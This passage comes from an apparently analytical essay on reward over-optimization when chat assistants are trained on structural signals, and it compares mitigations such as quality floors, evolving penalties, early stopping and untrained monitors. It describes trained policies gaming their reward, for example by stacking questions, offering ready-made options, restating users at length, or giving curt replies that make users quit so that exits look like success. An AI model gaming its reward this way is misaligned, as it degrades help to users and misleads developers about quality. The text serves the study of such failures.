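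As it had with single replies, the policy learned to stack several questions in one reply and to ask questions with ready-made options ("is it more that X, or is it that Y?"). The instructions for finding bad habits give stacked questions as a typical example but do not mention options, so the discovery of stacked questions is not entirely independent. The reward was the average of the reward model's scores and did not include the patient's reactions. The experiment therefore shows that using several turns is not enough alone to prevent gaming, but it does not test a reward for what the user does next.

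Retraining the reward model did not solve the problem either. Baldo and colleagues added about 15,000 pairs in which the preferred reply avoided the listed habits, but when they trained a policy on the new model, its quality still fell as its reward rose. They describe this policy's habits as mostly different from the earlier ones, but the list again includes stacked questions, ready-made options and long restatements of what the patient said, so retraining had not fully removed the habits it targeted.

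Evolving penalties stop a habit from taking over, but only after it has become common enough to notice. They can also introduce new biases. Two of the counselling penalties discourage hedged wording, which might make a policy overconfident, as the length penalty did for Lamparth and colleagues. Baldo and colleagues did not measure whether this happened.

### Putting less pressure on the signal

A developer can use a structural score to choose among a few finished replies without training on it. This limits how far rare replies can spread. Training with a weak KL penalty could raise the share of replies that echo the user from 1% to 92%. If the score instead picks the best of eight samples, users see an echo at most 7.7% of the time, because that is how often the eight include one. With 64 samples, the limit rises to 47%. Selection also does little to limit faults that are already common,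 and choosing among four candidates was enough to lengthen Chai's conversations.

The learned reward typically keeps rising after true quality has peaked, so a developer can try to stop training at the peak. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) describes one way to find it. The developer trains once without a KL penalty, notes the learned reward at which a more trusted measure of quality starts to fall, and then trains again only up to that reward. Meta's limit on win rates is a cruder version of this method.

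In Baldo and colleagues' experiment, stopping training at the best moment would have recovered about two-thirds of Dynalize's final advantage in counselling and three-fifths in stories. This is a best case for early stopping, because finding that moment required the same benchmark that measured success. The policy would also keep any bad habits it learned before the peak.

### Measuring without training

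The most cautious choice is to compute the structural signal but never use it as a reward. Suppose 600 of 1,000 users with a printer problem leave after one reply, 540 because the printer works and 60 because they gave up. An early exit means success 90% of the time. If the developer rewards early exits, the policy may learn curt replies that make another 300 users give up. Early exits rise to 900, but only 540 of them still come from working printers, so an early exit now means success 60% of the time. Without the reward, the policy has no particular reason to learn curt replies, and the signal stays informative for longer.

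Goldstein and colleagues' experiment shows the benefit of tracking a measure that isn't rewarded. Their form-only reward was at its maximum and gave no sign of a problem, but the falling word count revealed one.

A signal that isn't used in training can still become less informative as the policy changes. Gupta and Joshi cite a checker that correctly rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% from a stronger one. Developers therefore need to compare the signal with new user ratings from time to time. If they repeatedly choose the model version that scores best on the signal, they also bring back some of the pressure to game it. Someone also has to investigate what the signal flags before monitoring can improve anything.

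### What checking quality costs in privacy

Most of these safeguards give up some of the privacy that made structural signals attractive.

| Option | Failure it stops | Failure it leaves | Text that a person or model must read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | empty replies with perfect form, if content has enough weight | trading some quality for form | every training reply |
| Quality floor | reward for replies the judge rejects | errors the judge accepts, decline towards the floor | every training reply |
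| Removing style | reliance on the chosen feature | a shift to related features | every training reply |
| Evolving penalties | habits that spread widely | habits too rare or subtle to notice | every training reply |
| Ranking samples by form | takeover by rare, extreme replies | faults that are already common | none |
| Stopping early | late decline | habits learned before the peak | test conversations |
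| Untrained monitor | gaming of the signal | faults that do not change the conversation's form | a sample, for calibration |

The loss of privacy can be serious. Baldo and colleagues drew their counselling prompts from 10,000 samples of real people's conversations, which they anonymised and did not publish. Automated judging exposes less than human reading, but the company must still process the text.

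A developer could instead check quality on the text of conversations with volunteers or paid testers, and collect only lengths and timings from everyone else. This would miss problems that arise only on subjects testers avoid, which may be the subjects where privacy matters most. For a sensitive service, an untrained monitor calibrated on volunteers' conversations seems the best compromise, because the company can't leak transcripts it never stores.

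### The experiment that would settle most

Liao and colleagues compared separate and combined rewards, but they studied creative writing and did not test with ordinary users. A direct test would start from one assistant and train four versions: on structure alone, on a text-reading score alone, on their sum, and on structure with a quality floor. Users would be randomly assigned to one of these or to the original. The trained versions should end up equally far from the original in KL divergence, so that differences between them reflect which behaviour each reward encourages rather than how far training moved the model.

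Experts would check the accuracy of the answers. Users would rate their satisfaction straight away and report two weeks later whether the advice had worked and whether they regretted the time spent. The test should cover both repairs and casual company. If each user contributes one checked answer, detecting a rise in accuracy from 70% to 73% would take about 3,500 users per version.

If training on structure alone changed how often each form appeared but not the accuracy within each form, the KL derivation would hold in practice. If users liked the structure-only version at first but regretted it later, immediate ratings would be a poor safeguard. If neither combination did better than the text-reading score alone, there would be little reason to train on structure, though it could still be useful as a monitor.
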